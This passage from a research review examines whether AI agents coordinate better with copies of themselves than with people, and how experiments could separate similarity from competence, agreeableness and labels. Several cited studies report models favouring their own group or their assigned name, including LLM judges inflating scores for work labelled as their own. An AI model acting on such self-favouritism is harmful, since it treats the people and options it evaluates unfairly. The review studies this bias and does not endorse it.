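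Wang and colleagues then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The average choice in the first table rose to 6.72, and in all three tables the favouritism was no longer statistically significant.

This result is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for AI. The agents shortchanged others that ran on the same model when everyone was an AI, but treated both sides about equally when the groups were AI and humans. A preference for AI should have been strongest in the second case. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn group favouritism from human writing but also learn a norm that limits it towards humans.

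*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence for the first half of that explanation. In the study, models completed sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". Among models that could simply continue the text, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", compared with 68% higher in human-written web text. Models tuned to human preferences tended to show less of this bias.

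The comparison between the two conditions is imperfect because they differed in group size too. The human condition put all 64 agents in one group instead of two groups of 32. The comparison also uses only one small model, which is now old.

The agents had nothing to lose by favouring their group, either. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which used a similar task, attributes most of the apparent group effect to the fact that agents gave up nothing when they allocated points. Once they had to give something up, their behaviour depended increasingly on what they had seen their group do. The researchers also gave 15 models invented histories of their group's behaviour. When the group had treated everyone equally, favouritism was about zero, and when the group had favoured outsiders, the models did too.

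### "Another AI agent" or the model's own name

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models cooperate more when they think they are playing against themselves. They used a public goods game, in which players gain as a group by contributing to a common pool but each does better by keeping its own points. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to contribute. A player's payoff for the round is

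(10 − C) + 1.6 × T / 2

where C is the player's own contribution and T is the total from both. Each point contributed costs the player one point and returns 0.8 to each of them. If both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points. If neither contributes, each keeps 10. A player that keeps everything while its partner contributes everything gets 18 and leaves the partner with 8.

Long and Teplica matched GPT-4o against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3 235B. In some games, they told each model only that it was playing "another AI agent". In others, they told it, falsely, that its opponent was the same model as itself. They also told some models to prioritise collective welfare and others to maximise their own payoff, and gave the rest only the rules. A second study repeated the games with reworded prompts.

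The table shows how much the average contribution per round changed when a model saw its own name instead of "another AI agent". Both players had the same kind of instruction.

| Instruction | Prompts | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Original | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Collective | Reworded | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Neutral | Original | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
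| Neutral | Reworded | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Selfish | Original | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Selfish | Reworded | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

With the original prompts, models with the collective instruction contributed less when told their partner had their own name, and models with the selfish instruction contributed more. One passage in the paper states that selfish pairs also contributed less, but the published averages and the paper's summary contradict this.

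The increase among selfish pairs may be due to a missing instruction. In the full prompts printed in the paper's appendix, the original own-name version doesn't tell the models to be selfish. If the models received that text, they may have contributed more simply because they weren't told to maximise their own payoff. The reworded version includes the instruction, and the increase nearly disappeared in that version.

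A missing instruction can't explain why the collective effect also shrank. But besides changing the wording, the second study stopped reminding the models every round who they were playing and stopped asking for their reasoning before each contribution. In the first study, Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally remarked on the repeated reminders, and in one game it counted seven.

Both players received the label, so after the first round each was also reacting to a partner whose behaviour the label might have changed. The first round therefore gives the clearest evidence that the label itself matters. In the original study, first-round contributions differed by two to three points for every model except Llama 4.

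In a third study, four real copies of one model played together, and the prompt either named the model or said "AIs". Because the partners were copies in both cases, the comparison shows the effect of naming them accurately. With the collective instruction, naming the model raised contributions by up to nearly 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and up to 1.5 for Llama 4, whereas it had lowered both models' contributions in the original two-player games. With the selfish instruction, it lowered Llama 4's contributions and raised Qwen3's. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The study had no groups of four different models, so it can't show whether real similarity made cooperation easier.

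*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested models in a prisoner's dilemma by telling them that their partner was anywhere from 0% to 100% similar to them. This could lead them to cooperate, but the effect differed drastically between models. Some cooperated much less when the prompt described the similarity score in terms of differences instead of commonalities. The models responded to changes in the payoffs much as a formal theory predicted, and matched it more closely when they reasoned for longer. That points more to a calculation like Hofstadter's superrationality, in which a player expects a similar partner to make the same choice, than to favouritism. Cooperation based on similarity became very difficult with more than two players.

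### Telling a model that it is someone else

Researchers can also change what a model is told about itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to put one of two AI names next to each word. A model that always pairs its own name with good words and its rival's with bad ones scores 100%, and a model with no preference scores about 50%.

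GPT-4o strongly preferred its own name on its public website. The preference disappeared in the programming interface, where no hidden instruction told it which model it was. Lehr and colleagues then gave it an identity in a single line of instructions.

| What GPT-4o was told | Preference for GPT over Gemini | Preference for GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 53% | 51% |
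| That it was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| That it was the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The preference depended on the name in the instructions rather than on which model was running. Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted in the same direction, but ended up nearly neutral when told it was ChatGPT. Models even favoured Kingo, an invented model, when told they were Kingo.

Mentioning a name alone did not have this effect, since telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" produced no comparable preference for ChatGPT. Lehr and colleagues also tried to rule out role-play by telling the models to be neutral and unbiased, which barely reduced the preference. This check is less convincing, because a model could keep playing its assigned role despite the instruction.

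The assigned identity also affected ratings in realistic decisions, but much less. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it gave a job candidate who praised ChatGPT and dismissed Gemini an average rating of 5.17 out of 7, and a candidate with the opposite opinions 4.98. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. Across ratings of candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the option linked to the assigned identity scored significantly higher in 20 of 24 comparisons, often by less than a quarter of a point.

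In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the stated author but not the judge's identity. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's sets from 1 to 7. Because the models wrote nothing themselves, judges could not respond to a model's writing style. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own sets once the team adjusted for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

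The team then took sets that a judge had rated about equally and presented each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Judges rated sets 0.43 points higher on average when told the selection was their own, while the true source made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges favoured sets labelled as their own. Six of them rated those sets higher than they had without a label and also rated sets labelled as another model's lower.

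Both labels describe the work of a language model, so a preference for AI in general can't explain the difference. Chae and colleagues also cite an experiment by Marioriyad and others in which judges favoured answers attributed to a human over those attributed to a language model. They cite another by Saraf and others in which the name Claude raised scores across judges and the name Gemini lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. Real names carry reputations, which may be why naming the authors slightly reduced self-preference in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues.

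The effect of a label also depends on what the judge is rating. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

### What each side expects of the other

A label can change a model's behaviour without making it favour its partner, by changing how it expects the partner to reason. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models on a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. If the others guess at random between 0 and 100, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. A lower guess therefore suggests that the player expects the others to reason more carefully.

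Kim told each model that its opponents were humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Twenty-one models guessed significantly lower against AI than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Adding "like you" lowered the mean guess only from 5.4 to 3.7. Kim calls this self-awareness, but models could produce the same result just by expecting AIs to reason further than people. Kim used a single set of prompts and warns that the wording may affect the results.

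People make a similar adjustment. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the three-player version for money, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess fell from 29 to 23, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 who guessed 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four said they expected them to cooperate.

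Practice may account for part of the change, because the games against models always came later. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the comparable game against students came first, the difference in average guesses was no longer significant. The share of zeros still rose, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but this increase was not quite significant.

The students' expectations were also wrong, because both models had guessed 50. The mistake didn't hurt them in this game, since any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. In a game that rewarded matching choices, a student who chose 0 for the same reason would have failed.

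Expecting something different from an AI does not necessarily make people less cooperative. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that, once players could communicate, people cooperated no less with a chatbot than with another person. But the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, while the most common strategy against the chatbot was to cooperate every time. The partner itself changed along with the label, so this difference can't be attributed to the label alone.

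*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) isolated the effect of the label by putting three people and a simple program in a public goods game and describing the program as either a human or an AI. Among 236 participants, any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. But players saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell how much the program had contributed. Mutzner and colleagues note that earlier experiments with pairs, where each player can see what the other does, have usually found less cooperation with AI than with people.

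### How much smoothness a label can produce

Telling a model who its partner is can't supply missing information or a shared code. In the Cat and Dog game, models did worse when they were told that their partner was an identical copy, because they took the risk of relying on a shared code they didn't have. AI-AI interaction can also go smoothly without a label. In the tangram game, two copies of GPT-5 ended far more accurate than mixed pairs, although nobody had told the players what kind of partner they had.

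Labels can have a larger effect when players must decide how much to cooperate. In Long and Teplica's game, every extra point contributed raises the players' combined payoff by 0.6 points. With the reworded selfish prompts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 together contributed about 0.7 points more per round under their own names, which added 0.4 points to their combined payoff. Moving from no cooperation to full cooperation would have added 12 points. At the peak, the four copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction each contributed nearly 2.5 extra points, which added almost 6 points to the group's payoff, a quarter of the most that cooperation could add.

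Labelling the partner truthfully can therefore make copies of a model noticeably more cooperative, but the same kind of label reduced cooperation in other games. None of these experiments found that models consistently cooperate better with a partner when told it is an AI. The effect of a label under one prompt is a poor guide to the size, or even the direction, of its effect under another.

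## Experimental designs that isolate the effect of similarity

None of the experiments described so far varied the actual partner, the stated partner and the wording of the messages separately. Varying all three separately can distinguish the rival explanations, but only if the measure excludes how good each partner is in general.

### What each partner brings and what the pair adds

We can write a pair's score, such as its accuracy, as a sum of four parts:

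score = m + xᵢ + yⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here m is the general level for the task. Partner i adds xᵢ in its role and partner j adds yⱼ in the other, regardless of whom each is paired with. The last term, cᵢⱼ, is what the combination of i and j adds. A model that identifies the pictures accurately, or defers to every partner, has a higher x or y. An effect of similarity can only appear in c, although c may contain other effects too.

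Suppose that combinations add nothing and that the partners take turns in both roles, so each person contributes h and each model contributes a. Two people then score m + 2h, two models score m + 2a, and a person and a model score m + h + a. The double difference compares all three:

double difference = AI-AI + human-human − 2 × human-AI

With these scores the terms cancel to zero, however capable the models are. The result is also zero for the hypothetical successes of 60, 70 and 80 in 100, but it is 20 for 60, 60 and 80. If the partners keep their roles, we subtract the score for each of the two mixed arrangements once instead of subtracting one score twice.

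The experiment needs both same-kind pairings, AI-AI and human-human. Comparing only AI-AI with human-AI conversations measures a − h plus any effect of the combination, so a more capable model looks like a better match. In the judging study by Awuni and colleagues, the uncorrected measure of family bias correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers.

### The tangram game

In the last block of the tangram game, the double difference in accuracy was

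0.99 + 0.93 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.52

Mixed pairs scored 26 points below the midpoint of the other two pair types. The double difference, which is twice this gap, was 0.56 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.29 in the first block, so more than half of it was present before the partners had built up a history.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and this ceiling distorts the calculation. If replacing a person with a model always multiplies the odds of success by nine, and two people succeed 50% of the time, then a mixed pair succeeds 90% of the time and two models 98.8%. The double difference is −0.31, even though pairing two models has no extra effect on the odds, because the second replacement could raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

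Log-odds remove this distortion. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper limit, and in the imaginary example they give a double difference of exactly zero. For the last block of the tangram game they give

4.60 + 2.59 − 2 × 0.85 = 5.49

compared with 1.37 for the first block. Put another way, the typical odds of success in same-kind pairs were twice those of mixed pairs at the start and nearly 16 times at the end. The ceiling therefore did not create the effect and probably hid some of its growth. But log-odds are very sensitive near 100%. If the AI pairs had scored 98% instead of 99%, the figure would have been 4.78.

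Mixed pairs did worse than both kinds of same-kind pair, so the double difference stays positive on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. This also rules out the version of the competence explanation in which a pair does only as well as its weaker member. In that case, two people might score 60%, two models 90% and a mixed pair 60%, which gives a double difference of 0.30 without any similarity effect. But the weaker member couldn't bring a mixed pair's score below that of the worse same-kind pair.

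The double difference can be large even when AI pairs converge less smoothly than human pairs. In the last round of the basket game by Zeng and colleagues, it was at least 0.90 + 0.77 − 0.40 − 0.80 = 0.47, if mixed pairs were roughly 40% accurate with an AI director and at most 80% accurate with a human one.

### Whose likeness matters

The double difference can't tell us which partners benefit from being alike. The tangram figures fit three quite different accounts equally well.

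- GPT-5 is a poor partner in general. Replacing one person with it costs 23 points, so two copies should reach only 47%. They reach 99% because the copies have a rapport worth 52 points.
- GPT-5 is a good partner in general. Replacing the remaining person in a mixed pair gains 29 points, so two people should reach only 41%. They reach 93% because people have a rapport worth 52 points.
- Neither kind has a special rapport. People and GPT-5 misunderstand each other, which costs every mixed pair 26 points.

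Only the account in which the copies have a rapport matches the hypothesis that AI agents get along unusually well. More games of the same three types would not distinguish the accounts, because all three predict the same scores. We need to compare more and less similar pairs within each kind, such as people who do or don't share a first language, and models from the same or different developers.

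Adding a second model splits the double difference into two parts. Let H be a person and let A and B be models from different developers. Averaged over the two models, the double difference equals

[(AA + BB) / 2 − AB] + [AB + HH − HA − HB]

The left bracket is the advantage two copies of a model have over two models from rival developers. The right bracket is the double difference for models from different developers, so it covers whatever AI systems in general have in common. With at least two models from each developer, we can split the left bracket further into the gain from being the same model and the gain from belonging to the same family.

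In an invented example with equally capable models, pairs of copies score 90, different models from one family 84, models from different families 80, human-AI pairs 70 and human pairs 85. The double difference for copies is 90 + 85 − 2 × 70 = 35 points. Of these, 6 come from being copies (90 − 84), 4 from belonging to the same family (84 − 80), and the remaining 25 from both being AI. Someone who tested only copies would attribute all 35 to the pair being the same model. The 25 points could still come from people understanding one another, so the experiment also needs to vary the human pairs.

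Zeng and colleagues tried a few pairs of different models in the basket game. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% accuracy whichever of them gave the descriptions, compared with 77% for copies of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8% when GPT-5.2 was the director and 63% when it was the matcher. Copies may have had an advantage, but each figure comes from at most two games, and nobody paired Gemini or Claude with a copy of itself. Without those games, we can't tell whether a mixed pair did badly because the two models were a poor match or because one of them is bad at the task.

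### One experiment for five explanations

A full experiment would use five kinds of pair: two copies of a model, two models from one family, two models from different families, a person with a model, and two people. It would test each kind of pair under every combination of two other factors.

The instructions describe the partner as either "a person" or "an AI", chosen at random, so the description is false for many pairs. Human participants would have to agree beforehand to possible deception and learn the truth afterwards. The two descriptions should have the same length and position in the instructions, and nothing else should change with them, whereas something else apparently did in Long and Teplica's public goods game.

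The messages arrive either as written or in neutral wording. Putting them into a fixed form, such as a list of the features the writer mentioned, is safer than having an ordinary language model rewrite them, which would make human messages sound like a model's. People should compare a sample of the originals with the rewritten versions to check that no information was lost.

With five kinds of pair, two statements and two kinds of wording, the experiment has 20 groups. Each pair first exchanges a few messages about a set of ambiguous figures, without knowing what will follow. It then does three tasks in random order, with new figures each time.

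- In the matching task, each partner silently picks a figure, and both score if they pick the same one.
- In the differing task, both score if they pick different ones.
- In the bargaining task, they exchange offers to divide a sum, and each has a private minimum.

The partners have no player numbers in the first two tasks, because copies could use the numbers to choose differently. The table shows the double difference each explanation predicts if it alone applies.

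| Explanation | Matching | Differing | Bargaining | When the stated partner changes | When the wording is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge and habits | Positive, largest for copies | Negative, most of all for copies | Positive or negative | Little change | Part of it remains |
| Agreeableness | About zero | About zero | Zero or negative | Little change | Little change |
| Competence | About zero | About zero | About zero | Little change | Little change |
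| Missing private information or stakes | About zero | About zero | Zero if every pair has the same information and stakes | Little change | Little change |
| In-group preference | About zero | About zero | Positive when the statements are true | Follows the statement | Little change |

If partners simply follow fixed habits, the double difference should be the same size in the matching and differing tasks but have the opposite sign. It was 42 points in the earlier matching calculation, and it becomes −42 when the partners have to differ.

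The entry for agreeableness in bargaining is negative, even though two agreeable partners strike the most deals, because one partner who gives way is usually enough. If people give way 30% of the time and models 80%, independently of each other, two people reach a deal 51% of the time, a mixed pair 86% and two models 96%. Replacing one person with a model adds 35 percentage points, but replacing the other adds only 10, so the double difference is 0.51 + 0.96 − 2 × 0.86 = −0.25.

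The rows for competence and agreeableness are similar, so we have to use the scores to tell them apart. Competent partners find deals worth more to both sides, while agreeable partners close more deals but often on poor terms for one side. If a preference for familiar wording affects the results, the double difference should shrink when the messages are neutral and stay the same when the statement changes.

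Money is the hardest factor to equalise, because experimenters can pay people for their points but a model gains nothing from its score. They could instead vary how much they pay people. If human pairs agree just as readily for a few cents as for a day's wage, the models' lack of stakes is unlikely to explain how smoothly they agree.

### Was it the partner?

An agent can change during a conversation even when its partner isn't the cause. Researchers can test for this with a control in which the model continues alone. Kong and colleagues found that conversations levelled off in much the same way without a partner.

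*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) applied the same control to a different outcome. Eight copies of a Qwen3 model, each with a private briefing, discussed how to divide a budget for 30 rounds. Before and after the discussion, they took a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets. Other copies got the briefing but no discussion, and a third set wrote alone for 30 rounds with the same number of calls to the model.

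| Total change across five personality traits | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Briefing, then writing alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefing, then discussion | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Discussion clearly increased the change compared with the briefing alone, but solitary writing produced about three quarters of that increase. The remaining gap between the two was not statistically significant in either scenario. Without the solitary condition, the whole increase would have looked like the partners' influence on one another.

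Another control removes the partners' shared history. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) built artificial pairs for a tangram game by combining one speaker's round with a round from a different game, in which someone described the same figure at a similar stage. The study measured how often a turn contained wording that both partners used. Among people, the odds of this were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. Among copies of GPT-5, an average of 97.9% of turns contained shared wording in real pairs, compared with 98.2% in artificial ones.

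So the copies shared wording whether or not they had played together, which makes high overlap between two models' descriptions poor evidence that they have developed names of their own. GPT-5's turns were also about eight times as long as people's, so almost any two of its turns would share some wording. The result is weaker evidence about accuracy, which was 95% and left little room for practice to help.

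Experimenters could test whether history matters for accuracy by replacing one partner halfway through a game with another copy of the same model. The new copy would have seen the earlier messages of this game, the messages of a different game, or no messages. All three replacements should do about equally well if copies succeed because they interpret figures alike from the start. If copies instead succeed by using names they developed during the game, only the replacement that had seen this game's messages should do well.

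Researchers could also replay recorded descriptions from an earlier game to a new matcher. The director then can't respond to this matcher's mistakes, so any loss of accuracy compared with live play measures how much the director's adaptation helps.

### Equal costs, memory and manners

People shorten their messages because typing takes effort, but writing an extra sentence takes a model no effort. Deducting points for each word gives both a reason to be brief. Suppose a correct choice in the tangram game earns 10 points and each word loses 0.1. With the accuracy and message lengths from the last block, human pairs would average 8.7 points per turn, AI pairs 4.3 and mixed pairs 4.0. Human pairs would then be far ahead of AI pairs instead of slightly behind them, but the double difference would be 5.0 points, almost the same as the 5.2 points without the deduction. These figures only rescore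 the old results, and players who faced a real deduction would have written differently.

Asking for brevity is not an adequate substitute. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, ran 40 basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. When asked in general terms to be informative but concise, GPT-5.2 wrote an average of 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 wrote 710. When told to use as few words as possible, they wrote 63% and 76% less, respectively. Accuracy was high in both conditions, although GPT-5.2's fell to 92.5% in the last round under the stricter prompt. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as answer format, so the order to be brief may not explain the whole reduction.

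That experiment also gave the models pictures of earlier rounds, which the original basket study had not. Accuracy no longer collapsed as the game went on, so the missing pictures may have contributed to the decline in the original study. A fair comparison must either show the earlier rounds to both people and models or hide them from both. Zeng and colleagues note as another limitation that two instances of one model may accept a proposed name more readily than two different models or two people would.

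Experimenters can also vary how many facts each partner alone knows and check whether this changes the difference in how smoothly AI-AI and AI-human pairs converge. If AI pairs converge more smoothly only when both partners can see the facts, the cause is what the partners know rather than their similarity.

To separate the effect of agreeableness from that of similarity, experimenters could use versions of a model that differ in how often they drop a correct answer when a partner contradicts them, changing one partner at a time. If agreeableness makes interactions smooth, a more stubborn version should agree less with people and with the original model, by about the same amount. If agreement drops only with the original model, the loss of similarity is the better explanation.

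Finally, each task should come in several wordings. Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals in their lamp game "red light" and "blue light" and, in another version, translated the whole description into German. The payoffs stayed the same, but the models' choices changed. GPT models, for example, chose the safe option of removing the wall more often when the lights were red and blue. A double difference that appears in only one wording probably reflects that wording.

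### Degrees of likeness

The designs so far compare a few categories, such as copy, relative and stranger. A graded measure of similarity gives more information, because it can show whether the effect grows steadily with similarity, as it should.

Developers save checkpoints, which are versions of a model from different points in its training. An experimenter with access to these can pair the finished model with progressively earlier ones. Early checkpoints are less capable as well as less similar to the finished model, so the experimenter has to subtract what each checkpoint contributes when paired with other partners before assessing how well the two work together.

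Overlap in mistakes provides a measure for models with no common history. The experimenter gives every model the same set of unrelated questions and calculates how often two of them choose the same wrong answer. The combination term from the start of this section then becomes

cᵢⱼ = δ × sᵢⱼ + remainder

where sᵢⱼ is the overlap between partners i and j and δ is how much the score rises with overlap. Ability must come out first here too, since more accurate models tend to share more mistakes.

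People can answer the same questions, so overlap can be measured the same way for human-model pairs as for pairs of models. If only similarity matters, a person and a model with an overlap of 0.3 should do as well as two models with an overlap of 0.3, after adjusting for how much each partner generally contributes to a pair's performance. If the human-model pairs do worse, some other difference between people and models is affecting performance.

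Simple matching games allow an even stricter test. The experimenter records what each player chooses alone, then calculates how often any two players would match if they kept to those habits. Only a match rate above that prediction suggests that the partners are adjusting to each other.

### Borrowing from the study of human groups

Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether two people especially like each other or are just friendly and likeable in general. David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the social relations model for this in the late 1970s. It has the same four parts as the equation above. In an example from *Social Relations Modeling Information* (Kenny, 1998), Sandy's trust in Mark depends on how much Sandy trusts people in general, how much people in general trust Mark, and a relationship effect, which is whatever trust remains. *What LLM Agents Say When No One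 Is Watching* (2026) cites the model as a reason to treat an agent's messages as dependent on its relation to a particular partner.

The usual design is a round robin, in which every member of a group meets every other. A group of n people makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Kenny requires at least four members, and researchers typically use many separate groups of four to six, according to *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*. *ARRMA*, a paper on how people predict one another's behaviour, points out that the parts can't be separated for individuals if each person meets only one partner. The tangram and basket games have this limitation. Even then, random assignment gives a valid double difference for people and models as groups.

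A round robin could combine four people with four models. The people form six pairs, and the models form six pairs of different models and four pairs of copies of the same model. Each person also plays with each model, which makes 16 mixed pairs. Each of the 32 games uses new figures, so that nobody carries a name from one partner to the next. The order of the games should be random, because people gain experience while a model starts each game afresh.

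A model can play with an exact copy of itself, but a person can't, so the diagonal of a human round-robin table is empty, which complicates the calculations. We can estimate what each model contributes from its games with others, predict how well two copies of it should do together, and compare that prediction with their actual results.

Each pair has to play at least twice, because after a single game researchers can't tell whether the pair is well matched or was lucky. An advantage counts as part of the relationship only if it recurs in another game or on another measure.

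Small groups also exaggerate the differences between members. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives an example with six people, whose average ratings of others have a variance of 1.77. Correcting for the fact that each person rated only five partners reduces this to 1.31. A table that ranks models as partners after pairing each with only three or four others will exaggerate their differences in the same way.

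The original model is for continuous scores. If the outcome is success or failure, we can model the log-odds of success with the same four parts. *A dynamic social relations model for clustered longitudinal dyadic data* extends the approach to ordered categories such as ratings.

### What counts as a separate observation

Messages from the same conversation are not independent observations. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat each group of eight interacting copies as one observation, because the copies share a history. The usual correction for this dependence is the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of agents in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. The highest correlation they found was about 0.13, which gives a design effect of about 1.9. At that level, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones.

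Very small experiments can't reach the usual standard of statistical significance (p < 0.05) in a permutation test. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are 20 ways to divide the six results between the conditions. Even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

The same limit applies to model families. To test whether models from the same developer do better together, we can regroup the models at random into "families" and count how often the advantage is at least as large as the one observed. Six models, two from each of three developers, can form pairs in only 15 ways, so the smallest possible p is 1/15, or 0.067. Eight models from four developers can form pairs in 105 ways, which lowers the smallest possible p to about 0.01 and makes a convincing result possible.

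Repeated games don't make up for a lack of models. If the similarity effect varies between families with a standard deviation of τ, the uncertainty (standard error) of its average is

√(τ² / M + σ² / (M × R))

where M is the number of families, R is the number of games for each, and σ is the variation between games. More games shrink only the second term. With four families and a τ of 10 percentage points, the standard error can't fall below 5 points even after a million games. Newsom (2019), in *Sample Size Issues and Power*, gives the same general advice, that more groups usually matter more than more cases in each group.

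An experiment needs about ten model families to have a good chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points with that much variation. Few developers have competitive models that were built independently, and distillation and shared data make even those less independent than they seem. For now, experimenters can establish an effect for particular models much more easily than for AI agents in general.

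### How many people it takes

The number of human participants needed depends on the size of the effect and the acceptable chance of missing it. Researchers commonly aim for a power of 80%, which means that four out of five such experiments would detect a real effect, according to UCLA's guide to the subject.

Take a design with fixed roles and four kinds of pair: two people, a human director with an AI matcher, an AI director with a human matcher, and two copies of one model. With n pairs of each kind, the variance of the double difference is 4σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between pairs. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the double difference D must be about 2.8 times its standard error, so

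n = 4 × 2.8² × σ² / D²

A reasonable guess for σ is 20 percentage points. Over ten turns with 70% accuracy, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 14 points, and real differences between pairs might add the same amount of variance again. Each person takes part once, so the experiment needs 4n people.

| Double difference to detect | Pairs of each kind | People |
|---|---|---|
| 52 points, as in the tangram game | 5 | 20 |
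| 20 points | 32 | 128 |
| 10 points | 126 | 504 |
| 5 points | 502 | 2,008 |

The row for 20 points matches the 128 participants Newsom (2026) gives for a medium-sized effect in a design with two crossed factors. Newsom adds that effects of combinations are often smaller than medium, so it is wise to plan for more participants. Some participants will also drop out. If 35% do, as in the first tangram experiment, a study that needs 504 people would have to recruit almost 780.

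Testing whether the stated partner or the wording changes the double difference requires a larger sample. The double difference estimated from each half of the sample has twice the variance of the full-sample estimate, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a change of 10 points therefore takes about 2,000 people, four times as many as detecting a double difference of that size. The same people can serve for both tests because the experiment varies the stated partner and the wording independently.

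AI pairs need no recruitment, so experimenters can run them first, with every label, wording and model family. If neither the label nor the wording makes any difference in these pairs, experimenters might test both on a smaller scale with people and spend the money saved on the basic comparison of pairings. They can't skip the human groups, because a statement that has no effect on a model may still change how a person treats the model.

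## How to judge whether a simulated interaction is realistic

A simulated pair should agree as readily as the people it represents. People who are alike get on easily, so a realistic simulation can show a similarity effect too. A simulation of two old colleagues arranging a meeting, for example, should go smoothly. If a shared background raises the agreement rate of real pairs by ten percentage points, it should raise the rate of simulated pairs by the same amount.

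### Name the people, the task and the outcome

A simulation can be realistic for one group of people and not for another. In the customer-service experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulated success rate was almost exactly right for White speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The task determines which human conversations to use for comparison. A simulated customer replaces a person who talks to an AI agent, so the benchmark is human-AI conversation. For a simulated town, the benchmark is human-human conversation, because the inhabitants replace people who talk to each other.

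The right outcome to compare depends on the decision the simulation will inform. A company choosing between two agents needs simulated customers to rank them correctly, even if both success rates are ten percentage points too high. But if the company is deciding how many staff to keep for failed calls, it needs an accurate success rate.

Researchers can then apply five standards, listed here from weakest to strongest.

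1. An observer can't tell the simulated interaction from a human one.
2. The averages match.
3. The spread matches, including how often participants disagree.
4. The process matches, so participants ask questions, clear up misunderstandings and refuse offers about as often as people do.
5. An intervention changes the simulation as it changes people.

A simulation can sometimes meet the stronger standard of reproducing outcomes without meeting the weaker one of producing humanlike messages. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, it reproduced an agent's success rates with human customers, although Claude's messages were quite unlike theirs.

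### Passing for human

Some researchers ask judges to tell human responses from simulated ones, and count it as evidence of validity if they can't. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) object in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* that the result depends on how fluent the judge expects a person to be, and doesn't show which human behaviours are missing. The tangram experiments support this objection, since the humanlike version of GPT-5 convinced most of its partners that it was human but still worked far less well with them than another person would have.

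### Matching the average but missing the spread

Suppose two people have to divide 100 points, and each has a private minimum. They reach a deal whenever their minimums add up to 100 or less. Half of people insist on at least 30 points and half on at least 60, so the average minimum is 45. If partners meet at random, a quarter of pairs deadlock because both people insist on 60. A simulation in which every negotiator insists on 45 matches the human average but predicts no deadlocks.

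Too little variation among simulated negotiators can also make a simulation too pessimistic about agreement. If half of people insist on at least 40 and half on at least 70, the average is 55. Only pairs in which both people insist on 40 can agree, so 75% of random pairs deadlock. If every simulated negotiator insists on the average of 55, every pair deadlocks.

A simulation can reproduce the right spread across individuals and still pair them unrealistically. In the first example, suppose the simulation includes both kinds of negotiator, but partners always have the same minimum because one prompt produced both. Half of the pairs will then deadlock instead of a quarter. Researchers therefore need to compare how much partners differ within pairs as well as how much individuals differ overall.

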